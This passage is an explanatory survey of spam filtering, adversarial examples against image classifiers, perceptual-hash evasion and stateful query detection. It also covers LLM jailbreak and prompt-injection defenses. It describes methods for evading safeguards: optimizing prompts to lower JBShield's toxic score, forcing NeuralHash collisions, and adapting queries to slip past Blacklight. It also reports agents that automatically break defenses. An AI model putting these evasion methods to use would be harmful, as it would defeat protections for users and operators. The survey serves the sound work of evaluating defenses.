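- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a public key. This kind of signature proves where a message came from and has nothing to do with attack signatures.
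- **DMARC** checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to messages that fail.

DKIM satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because a spammer who knows exactly how it works still cannot sign a message as a bank without that bank's private key.

Spammers can pass authentication, however, by registering a new domain and setting up all three standards correctly. Providers therefore also keep a reputation for each sender, based on its past mail. In the 2005 interview, Prakash predicted that spammers would register many domains and abandon each one when its reputation fell. The defense would work if reputations fell quickly enough to make replacing domains too expensive. Prakash was more worried about spammers who took over computers inside organizations with good reputations, and thought that stopping them would still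 require content filters.

Large providers now require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Since February 2024, Gmail has applied extra rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Gmail counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, so senders can't avoid the rules by splitting mail between them. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC and to include a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing mail. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Gmail can slow down or reject mail that fails authentication, and it began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025.

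These measures have reduced unauthenticated mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that unauthenticated messages fell by 75% after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for the 2024 rules, a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. These counts do not measure how much spam the rules prevented, because a spammer who sets up authentication properly also drops out of them.

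### How much spam still gets through?

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day. If the 99.9% figure is right, up to about 14 million unwanted messages a day could still get through, which is few for a service with over 2.5 billion users. These are Google's own numbers, and they do not include a false positive rate.

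Defenders seem to have kept up with ordinary bulk spam. In December 2002, Graham predicted that spammers would give up if everyone had a filter as good as his. Most Gmail users now have one that is at least comparable, by Google's figures, but spammers still send billions of messages a day.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from analyzing the content. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that a language model Google trained on spam, phishing and malware blocks 20% more spam than before. This suggests that analyzing the content still matters, though the figure cannot mean 20% more of the same mail if Gmail was already stopping 99.9% of it. Wen also describes attackers adjusting and returning in a second wave later in the holiday season. Exact fingerprints would work poorly against this much change. In a security whitepaper, Google reports that 63% of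 the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

Content-based and sender-based filtering also overlap. Graham's filter read the message headers as well as the text, so it learned the names of servers that spammers used. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two large language models as filters on a collection built from 3,300 real emails and 19,800 rewritten versions. The models detected phishing well, but their results depended on whether they received metadata, and they struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail. Even a model that understands the text well seems to need other information about the message.

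### Spam written by language models

Spammers can use language models to easily reword every copy of a message, which should make text-based fingerprints even less useful. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, describes a study of how often spammers use these models. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to analyze unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release and used those emails to calibrate programs that detect AI-written text.

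The researchers estimated that language models were writing at least 51% of the spam in the sample by April 2025. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. Some attackers also used the models to produce several versions of the same message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, did not consider this worrying as long as the spam remained text-based.

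The study gives some support for that view, because Barracuda's filters had detected every email in the sample, including the AI-written ones. But the sample could not include the messages that Barracuda missed, so the study does not show whether AI-written spam gets through more often.

Targeted phishing is harder to filter. An attacker who writes to a few chosen people can stay far below Gmail's limit of 5,000 messages a day. The message may also contain no link or attachment. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that such conversational attacks made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

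For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarized the results and wrote a personalized message. About 10% of the recipients clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic phishing emails. The click rate was 24% for 100 emails personalized by a human researcher.

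The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or roughly half an hour of skilled work per click. The software cost about three cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. Until recently, the work involved kept targeted phishing rare, but these results suggest that it may not for much longer.

The university had whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter, so the experiment did not test whether a filter would have stopped the emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In that study, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated phishing emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. With so few emails, the true false positive rate could still be about 1%, which would be far too high for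 a large mail provider.

A filter's overall catch rate is a poor measure of how well it stops targeted phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda estimate that targeted messages make up only 0.1% of phishing emails but are linked to 66% of data breaches. A filter could therefore stop 99.9% of phishing emails and still miss every targeted one.

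## Why were defenses against adversarial examples broken so often?

A spammer without access to a filter's scores needed thousands of test messages to find the best words to add, but an attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate which changes will work best.

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of objects. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and that "cat" leads "dog" by 4 points for a particular photograph. If the attacker shifts every number by ε in whichever direction hurts "cat", the lead shrinks by

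ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If every weight has a size of 0.05 and ε is 8/255, a change people hardly notice, this moves the lead by about 4.8 points and the answer changes to "dog". Random noise of the same strength would typically move the lead by only about 0.1 points, because most of the shifts would cancel out.

A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to an image are small enough. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how strongly each color value affects the output, then changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction and repeats. Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013.

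Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarial examples correctly. Most of these attempts failed, so several groups tried to detect them and reject them instead. Detection seemed easier, although a later proof showed that the two problems are closely related. The detectors' designers assumed that altered images differ from natural ones in a way a program could learn to recognize.

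### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this assumption on ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

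Two of the detectors closely resembled the trained classifiers that now guard language models. Their designers had generated adversarial examples and trained a network to distinguish them from the original images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these detectors caught nearly all attacks made with two older methods. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the detectors on examples from their own stronger method, the detectors still caught at least 98% of new examples. But on CIFAR-10, which the designers had not claimed to protect, catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of harmless images.

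Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as a single system and searched for changes that would fool both. On MNIST, this worked for every image, and the changes were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

Keeping a protected model secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one such model on separate data, attacked the copy and tried the resulting images on the original. About 98% of the images fooled it, the same share as for an unprotected model.

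Designers had often tested their detectors only against weak attacks. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless images, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it.

In another case, the dataset was misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST images. Typical attacks changed those pixels slightly, but an attacker could leave them alone. The difference disappeared in CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector had found a feature of past attacks that attackers did not need, like the guards that reacted to the word "ignore".

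A detector that compared each image's internal representation with those of the training images did even worse on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, it rated the adversarial example as more typical than the original photograph. But on MNIST, it forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, which people could begin to notice.

It was also easy to stop testing too early. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to fool the detector and the classifier together, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They found that the quantity they were minimizing was poorly suited to their search method, replaced it, and got past the detector. If the detector's designers had tried only the first attack, they could reasonably have concluded that it resisted adaptive attackers.

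Using several detectors at once does not solve this problem, because an attacker can search for a change that evades all of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak detectors and found that they were not much harder to defeat than the individual detectors.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

Many other defenses changed the classifier or cleaned up the image before classifying it. They were not signature-based, because they didn't try to recognize attacks. But their designers made a related mistake by taking the failure of existing attack programs as evidence that the classifier had become more robust.

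In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find a useful direction. These classifiers still made mistakes on slightly altered images, but the usual way of finding those images had stopped working.

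Some defenses masked the gradient with operations that have no useful slope, such as steps that jump from one value to another. Others transformed the image randomly, so a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. A few passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too large or too small to use.

The designers had tested their defenses with strong iterative attacks, an improvement on the earlier detector papers. But these attacks follow the gradient, so a defense that hides the gradient can pass the test without making the classifier more reliable. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradients, for instance by using a smooth approximation of a non-differentiable step or by averaging over the defense's random choices.

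They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. When images were altered within the permitted limits, the four defenses they tested on CIFAR-10 classified between 0% and 9% correctly, and the two tested on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, classified 0% correctly. These figures are for the defenses without the adversarial training that some of their designers had added. The partially broken defense still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly.

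Athalye and colleagues also described signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even when the attacker may change an image without limit, because the attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

These checks can reveal a bad evaluation, but an evaluation that passes them may still be flawed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it misses some cases of gradient masking.

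### Better tests were still not good enough

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had made defenses more reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures. Most of the defenses added no robustness. They contacted the designers of every defense, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

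Many of the original evaluations reused attacks built to break earlier defenses. The evaluators did not consider how the new defense differed, so attacks that had once been adaptive were effectively static against it.

Other designers did build new attacks, but these maximized the wrong score. An attack searches for an image that maximizes a score meant to measure how close the image is to fooling the classifier. For some defenses, an image could get the best possible score and still not fool the classifier, so more computing time would not have helped.

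The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues often found that one or two parts of a complicated defense accounted for most of its effect, so they could concentrate on those. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own.

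*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) automated part of testing defenses by combining four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. All the settings are fixed, so a defense's designer cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. One of the four attacks works without gradients, which helps against gradient masking. It instead needs many queries to the model, which some other defenses try to detect by comparing successive queries.

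AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four attacks. Some attacks failed badly on particular classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Even when two attacks had similar success rates, they often succeeded on different images, so together they succeeded on more images than either did alone.

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and often found that the published accuracy under attack was over 10 percentage points too high. The attacks in the original evaluations were too similar to each other or had poorly chosen settings. A lack of computing power does not by itself explain the errors, because AutoAttack used about as much as the original evaluations had on average.

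A standard package of attacks such as AutoAttack is still partly static, because a designer can build a defense that happens to stop its four methods. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its default test but also accepts results from stronger or specially adapted attacks.

Peer reviewers also continued to miss plain errors. In 2024, the security conference IEEE S&P accepted a defense whose test code contained a bug. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) changed one line of the code, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Figures in the defense paper already showed that something was wrong with the evaluation.

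Defenses failed so often partly because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a designer has to show that none does. Attacks on image classifiers are also unusually easy to run. As Nasr and colleagues point out, simple programs that follow the gradient break these defenses far more effectively than people could by hand, which is rare in computer security.

### Training against new attacks

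One defense held up much better. In adversarial training, developers attack the classifier while they are training it and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Athalye and colleagues tested the version by Madry and colleagues (2018), which tries to solve

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's parameters. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and δ is the attacker's change, which may shift each color value by at most ε. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer part chooses the parameters that minimize the average error under those changes.

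In practice, the training program generates adversarial examples from a batch of images against the current parameters, adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting errors, and then repeats the process on the next batch with the new parameters. The designers of the two trained detectors generated adversarial examples only once, against an unprotected classifier, so training never included attacks on the finished system.

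The model by Madry and colleagues classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each color value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. The other defense that did not mask its gradient, by Na and colleagues, trained on a stored set of strong attacks on an earlier model and on quick, one-step attacks generated fresh during training. It classified 15% of images correctly, although the attacker could make changes only half as large. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that fresh attacks also need to be strong.

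Several designers combined adversarial training with their own defense, expecting the combination to be stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that in many cases it was weaker than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the added defense prevents the training program from finding strong attacks, so the classifier trains on weak ones.

Adversarial training is only a partial exception because developers have to decide in advance what the attacker may change. The formula above covers small shifts to every color value. An attacker who changes one color value by half its range barely alters the image, but that change is about 16 times larger than a limit of 8/255 allows. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training on one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Like the hardened PDF detectors, adversarial training depends on a realistic model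 of what attackers can do.

### Certified defenses

Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, because the attack program may miss the most damaging change. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a certain distance can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. One common method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with different random noise and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees the answer against larger changes, with a small chance of error because the number of copies is limited. New attacks cannot invalidate such a proof, but it covers only the chosen kind and size of change, usually a small one, and classifying many copies takes much more computing time. RobustBench mostly ranks defenses by how well they withstand actual attacks, so its rankings are a poor measure of progress in certified methods.

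### How robust are image classifiers in 2026?

AutoAttack is still the standard test for the RobustBench ranking (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary classifiers. The table below shows the most robust model in each category and the best ordinary classifier for the same images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of objects.

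| Images and permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per color value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per color value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack has risen from 47% in 2018 to about 75%, although the 2018 figure comes from a different attack. This progress has held up under a demanding standard test, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of these small, simple photographs under attack. If an attacker can choose among ten unrelated photographs, the chance that the attack works on at least one is about 1 − 0.753¹⁰, or 94%.

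Progress also seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. According to Bunzel, the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

The robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs. Where published figures allowed it, Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. On average, the robust models were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the category. For ImageNet, the difference was 8.5 points.

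This drawback would affect every image, including the great majority that no attacker has touched. The defense would hardly be worth using in a photo-sorting application, though it might be in a system that attackers have a strong reason to fool. Even there, the remaining error rate under attack would probably be too high for a company to rely on the classifier alone.

### Can AI agents break these defenses?

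Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks needed human experts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for defenses against adversarial examples and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating defenses.

For each defense, the agent received the code, 1,000 images to alter and a limit on the changes. It could make unlimited attempts. The researchers counted a defense as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half. In a March 2025 version of the study, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research defenses. Attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense, depending on the model.

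Most of this agent's 40 failures happened before it could attack the classifier properly. In 20 cases, it could not get the defense's code to work in the form the attack required, and in nine more it could not obtain a gradient. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The failure of these attacks is no sign that the 16 defenses would resist a human expert.

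A later version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), includes newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and 79% of the course versions. All the agents together broke 37% and 87%.

Some of these results may overstate what the agents could work out on their own, because the models' training data may have included published attacks on the same defenses. However, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results in the March tests. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking one implementation does not prove the underlying defense is worthless, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

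In mid-2025, agents could break some published defenses without help for a few dollars each, but most research code was too difficult for them. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so today's agents would probably break considerably more. Agents have also developed new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they studied and improved on existing attack programs for language models, and the resulting programs outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

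## Does matching more loosely solve the problem?

Flagging near matches as well as exact ones can catch attacks that have been changed slightly to get past a signature. But it also flags more innocent inputs, as with the pizza filter and the short antivirus signatures. How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are.

### How many of the alarms are real?

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 requests. Whoever reviews the alarms has 10,089 to look at, and only 90 of them, or 0.9%, are real. In general, if a share π of requests is malicious, the filter catches a share d of those, and its false positive rate is f, the share of real alarms is

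πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If the operator loosens the filter so that it catches 99 attacks and flags 3% of harmless requests, the nine extra attacks come with 19,998 extra false alarms, more than 2,000 for each extra attack caught. For half the alarms to be real, a filter that catches 90 attacks could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only triggers a slower and more accurate check, the operator has to run that check on about 1% of requests, which may be practical. If it closes an account or leads to a police report, 9,999 mistakes are far too many.

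### Perceptual hashes

Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash gives similar images similar hashes. One common algorithm, pHash, converts an image to shades of gray, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and measures how strongly it contains each of 64 broad patterns of light and dark. Each pattern gives one bit, which is 1 if its value is above the median and 0 otherwise. Two images match if their hashes differ in at most T of the 64 bits.

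Looser matching works well for finding copies of known images that nobody has tried to disguise. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) cites earlier studies in which perceptual hashes withstood resizing, recoloring, watermarks, cropping and blurring. An exact hash fails whenever an app compresses or resizes a picture, so child-protection organizations supply companies with perceptual hashes of known abuse images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had reported a database of 47.2 million entries by 2020.

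In 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos on users' devices with such a database before uploading them to iCloud. Anyone with a device could then study the hashing software. Jain and colleagues tested how well this kind of scanning would resist evasion, using five algorithms other than Apple's. Their attacker knew the threshold and could compute unlimited hashes, but did not know how the algorithm worked. For each algorithm, they ran 10,000 attacks on ordinary photographs, trying to alter each one enough that it no longer matched the original. All but one of the attacks succeeded, and most of the altered photographs looked almost the same as before.

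Widening the threshold forced the attacker to make larger changes. But even at the widest threshold Jain and colleagues tested, imperceptible changes were enough to evade detection for 73% to 100% of the images, depending on the algorithm. The table shows their rough estimates of how many innocent images each threshold would flag every day on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. They assumed a database of 100,000 images.

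| Algorithm | Narrow threshold | Medium threshold | Wide threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |

The numbers rise so steeply because each extra bit of tolerance admits many more hashes. The table's three thresholds for pHash are 6, 10 and 14 bits. About 83 million hashes lie within 6 bits of a given 64-bit hash, 184 billion within 10 and 65 trillion within 14.

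Jain and colleagues also assumed that one image in 10,000 was illegal, or 450,000 a day. Even if PDQ caught all of these at its narrowest threshold, fewer than a third of the flagged images would be illegal. When the database grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, PDQ's false positive rate rose from about 0.02% to 0.11%.

A wide enough threshold stops most evasion. With the larger database and the widest threshold, only 3.4% of the altered images got past pHash, but the rest matched only because they happened to resemble some other image in the database. The same threshold flagged 73% of innocent images even with the smaller database.

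Adding the altered images to the database would not help much either. When Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of the same image, the versions' hashes typically differed from each other by about the matching threshold, so a stored version would often fail to match a new one. Apple planned to act only after several matches on one account, but in the researchers' simple model, an altered illegal image was about as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, so counting matches hardly separated offenders from other users.

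### Forcing a false match

Apple's algorithm, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to summarize an image as 128 numbers, then converts those numbers into a 96-bit hash. For *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them white-box access.

Researchers changed the NeuralHash hashes of all 10,000 photographs they tried, in about five steps on average. They counted a single changed bit as a success, which would defeat only exact matching. But they still succeeded every time when they required more than half of the bits to change, and the pictures lost little quality. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the bits, while some basic edits changed around a third.

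Struppek and colleagues also made harmless images match a database, using the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the real one. They altered 10,000 unrelated images, and 90.8% ended up with exactly the same hash as one of the dog photographs, after about 1,200 steps on average. An attacker could send such images to innocent people to get them flagged, or send so many that the reviewers could not keep up.

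Forced collisions make it harder to choose a matching threshold, T. Raising T makes evasion harder, but it also makes collisions easier to force, because the attacker only has to get within T bits of a stored hash.

Keeping the algorithm on a company's server denies attackers white-box access but does not prevent evasion. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) cites experiments by Hao and colleagues, who evaded server-side perceptual hashing with only a limited number of queries. Changes that fool one algorithm also tend to fool others, so an attacker can practice on a public one.

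### Fingerprinting a user's queries

Another approach is to compare each input with other recent inputs instead of with old attacks. An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier usually submits thousands of slightly different versions of one image to find out which changes help. Ordinary users rarely do this. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed detecting the process of building an adversarial example. Its detector kept a separate history for each account and banned accounts whose queries were too similar, but an attacker could continue from another account.

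*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) stores fingerprints from all accounts together and rejects any query too similar to an earlier one. It first rounds an image's color values, which removes very small changes. It then takes every run of 20 consecutive values, of which a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,053, and hashes each run together with a secret random number. The 50 hashes that come first in numerical order form the fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of these hashes, so Blacklight rejects a query that shares more than 25 with an earlier one.

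The secret number works like a key in Kerckhoffs's scheme. An attacker who knows Blacklight's design still cannot calculate which parts of an image go into the fingerprint. Li and colleagues also thought they had found an invariant, since an attacker has to submit similar images to find an adversarial example that looks like the original.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. They also considered attackers who knew about Blacklight. Adding noise to the queries or rotating them did not prevent detection. Blacklight deletes its stored fingerprints every day or so, but an attacker who paused after each rejection until the next deletion would need about three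 years to complete an attack.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a faster method. An attacker can infer from each rejection that two queries were too similar. The researchers' attack programs used this to estimate how far apart queries had to be, then kept them just beyond that distance and replaced any that Blacklight still rejected. The attacker did not need to know the secret number or which detector was in use.

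Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks in this way and ran each on 100 images, with up to 100,000 queries per image. None of the original attacks succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted versions succeeded on 81% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 38% to 100% of the larger ImageNet photographs.

Evading Blacklight added little to the cost of an attack. One attack needed about 900 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,540 to fool one protected by Blacklight. At the prices online services charged, the additional queries cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, they cost about $18.

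Feng and colleagues then loosened Blacklight's threshold so that it would also reject queries that were less alike. Its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images because the attack programs automatically spaced their queries further apart. Combining Blacklight with a second detector did not help much, and one attack still succeeded on 95% of images.

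Attackers do have to submit related images, so Li and colleagues were partly right about the invariant, but the images can be less similar than those that existing attack programs submitted. Defenders had mostly set the threshold by trial and error. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attack queries such detectors can catch, and analyzed how these limits depend on the false positive rate and on how a detector measures similarity.

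### Fingerprinting a model's activations

Rewording a jailbreak changes its text, but the model still has to process the meaning of the request. A defense could therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. Fomin's classifiers, described earlier, also used activations.

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two directions in a model's activations to detect jailbreaks. The "toxic" direction is the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction is the main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. To compute a new prompt's toxic score, JBShield subtracts the average activations of harmless prompts from the prompt's activations and takes the cosine between the result and the toxic direction. It computes the jailbreak score in the same way, using the jailbreak direction and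 the average activations of plain harmful prompts. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

JBShield needs only 30 examples of each type of jailbreak, so developers could update it more easily than a classifier they have to retrain on new jailbreaks. Across nine types of jailbreak and five small open models, its detection accuracy averaged 95%. A second component changes the model's activations on suspicious prompts to make it more likely to refuse, which reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

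JBShield also detected some jailbreaks that differed from its examples. When Zhang and colleagues set it up with examples of one type of jailbreak and tested it on another, its accuracy on one model was usually above 84%. But it sometimes blocked harmless prompts because they were written like jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests in 850 jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, JBShield let through 91% to 97% of the prompts on three models, but only 19% on the other two.

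Zhang and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested this result with a new attack on the same model. They had white-box access to the model and the defense, and used a program to search for text to add to a harmful request.

When the program tried only to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, JBShield detected nearly all the results, and about 6% succeeded. Derya and Sunar then had the program lower the toxic score as well. For 100 harmful requests, it produced 88 candidate prompts, and 53.4% of these evaded the detector and got a harmful answer, which is 47 of the original 100 requests. When they set up JBShield again with different numbers of examples, the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. In the original setup, the success rate was 30.7% with the component that changes activations switched on.

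All 88 prompts still had a high jailbreak score. JBShield let them through because it requires both scores to be high, and the attacker had lowered the other. Flagging every prompt with a high jailbreak score would have caught them all, but would probably also have blocked many harmless requests written in a similar style.

### The replacement for JBShield

Derya and Sunar designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that does not use examples of jailbreaks at all. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for the last five tokens (words or parts of words). This gives 15 numbers. RTV compares them with the usual values for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. If x is the list of 15 numbers, its distance from a group with average μ is

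d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. RTV is closer to anomaly detection than to looser signature matching, since it stores what ordinary prompts look like.

At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had created to defeat JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133 (81.1%). These false positive rates are uncertain because the test included only 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts. They are also high for a chatbot that is rarely attacked. In the earlier example with a million requests, a 5% rate would produce 49,995 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

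Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The program had to push the activations away from the refusal pattern of harmless prompts to get a harmful answer, but keep them close to that pattern to evade RTV. It could rarely do both within the limit of 600 steps per request.

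This result is much better than JBShield's, but it comes from RTV's own designers, who tested RTV on a single model. Derya and Sunar mention earlier work in which attackers evaded similar detectors by directly manipulating a model's internal inputs, but they did not test RTV against such an attack.

RTV's clearest weakness is against jailbreaks written in natural language. It caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, even though nobody had adapted them to RTV. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite requests until another answers them. JBShield did better on these prompts, with 77% accuracy, but it had been given examples of them. Derya and Sunar explain that such prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a stricter threshold would also flag more ordinary requests.

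## What happened when published language-model defenses faced attacks built for them?

Like JBShield, other language-model defenses did much worse against attacks built for them. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested twelve defenses against such attacks. They released their results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

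Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols around it, so that the model can distinguish it and ignore any instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows the request. RPO adds automatically optimized text to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model itself, the first against jailbreaks and the other two against prompt injections. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard are guards. PIGuard comes from the researchers who found that many guards overreacted to the word "ignore".

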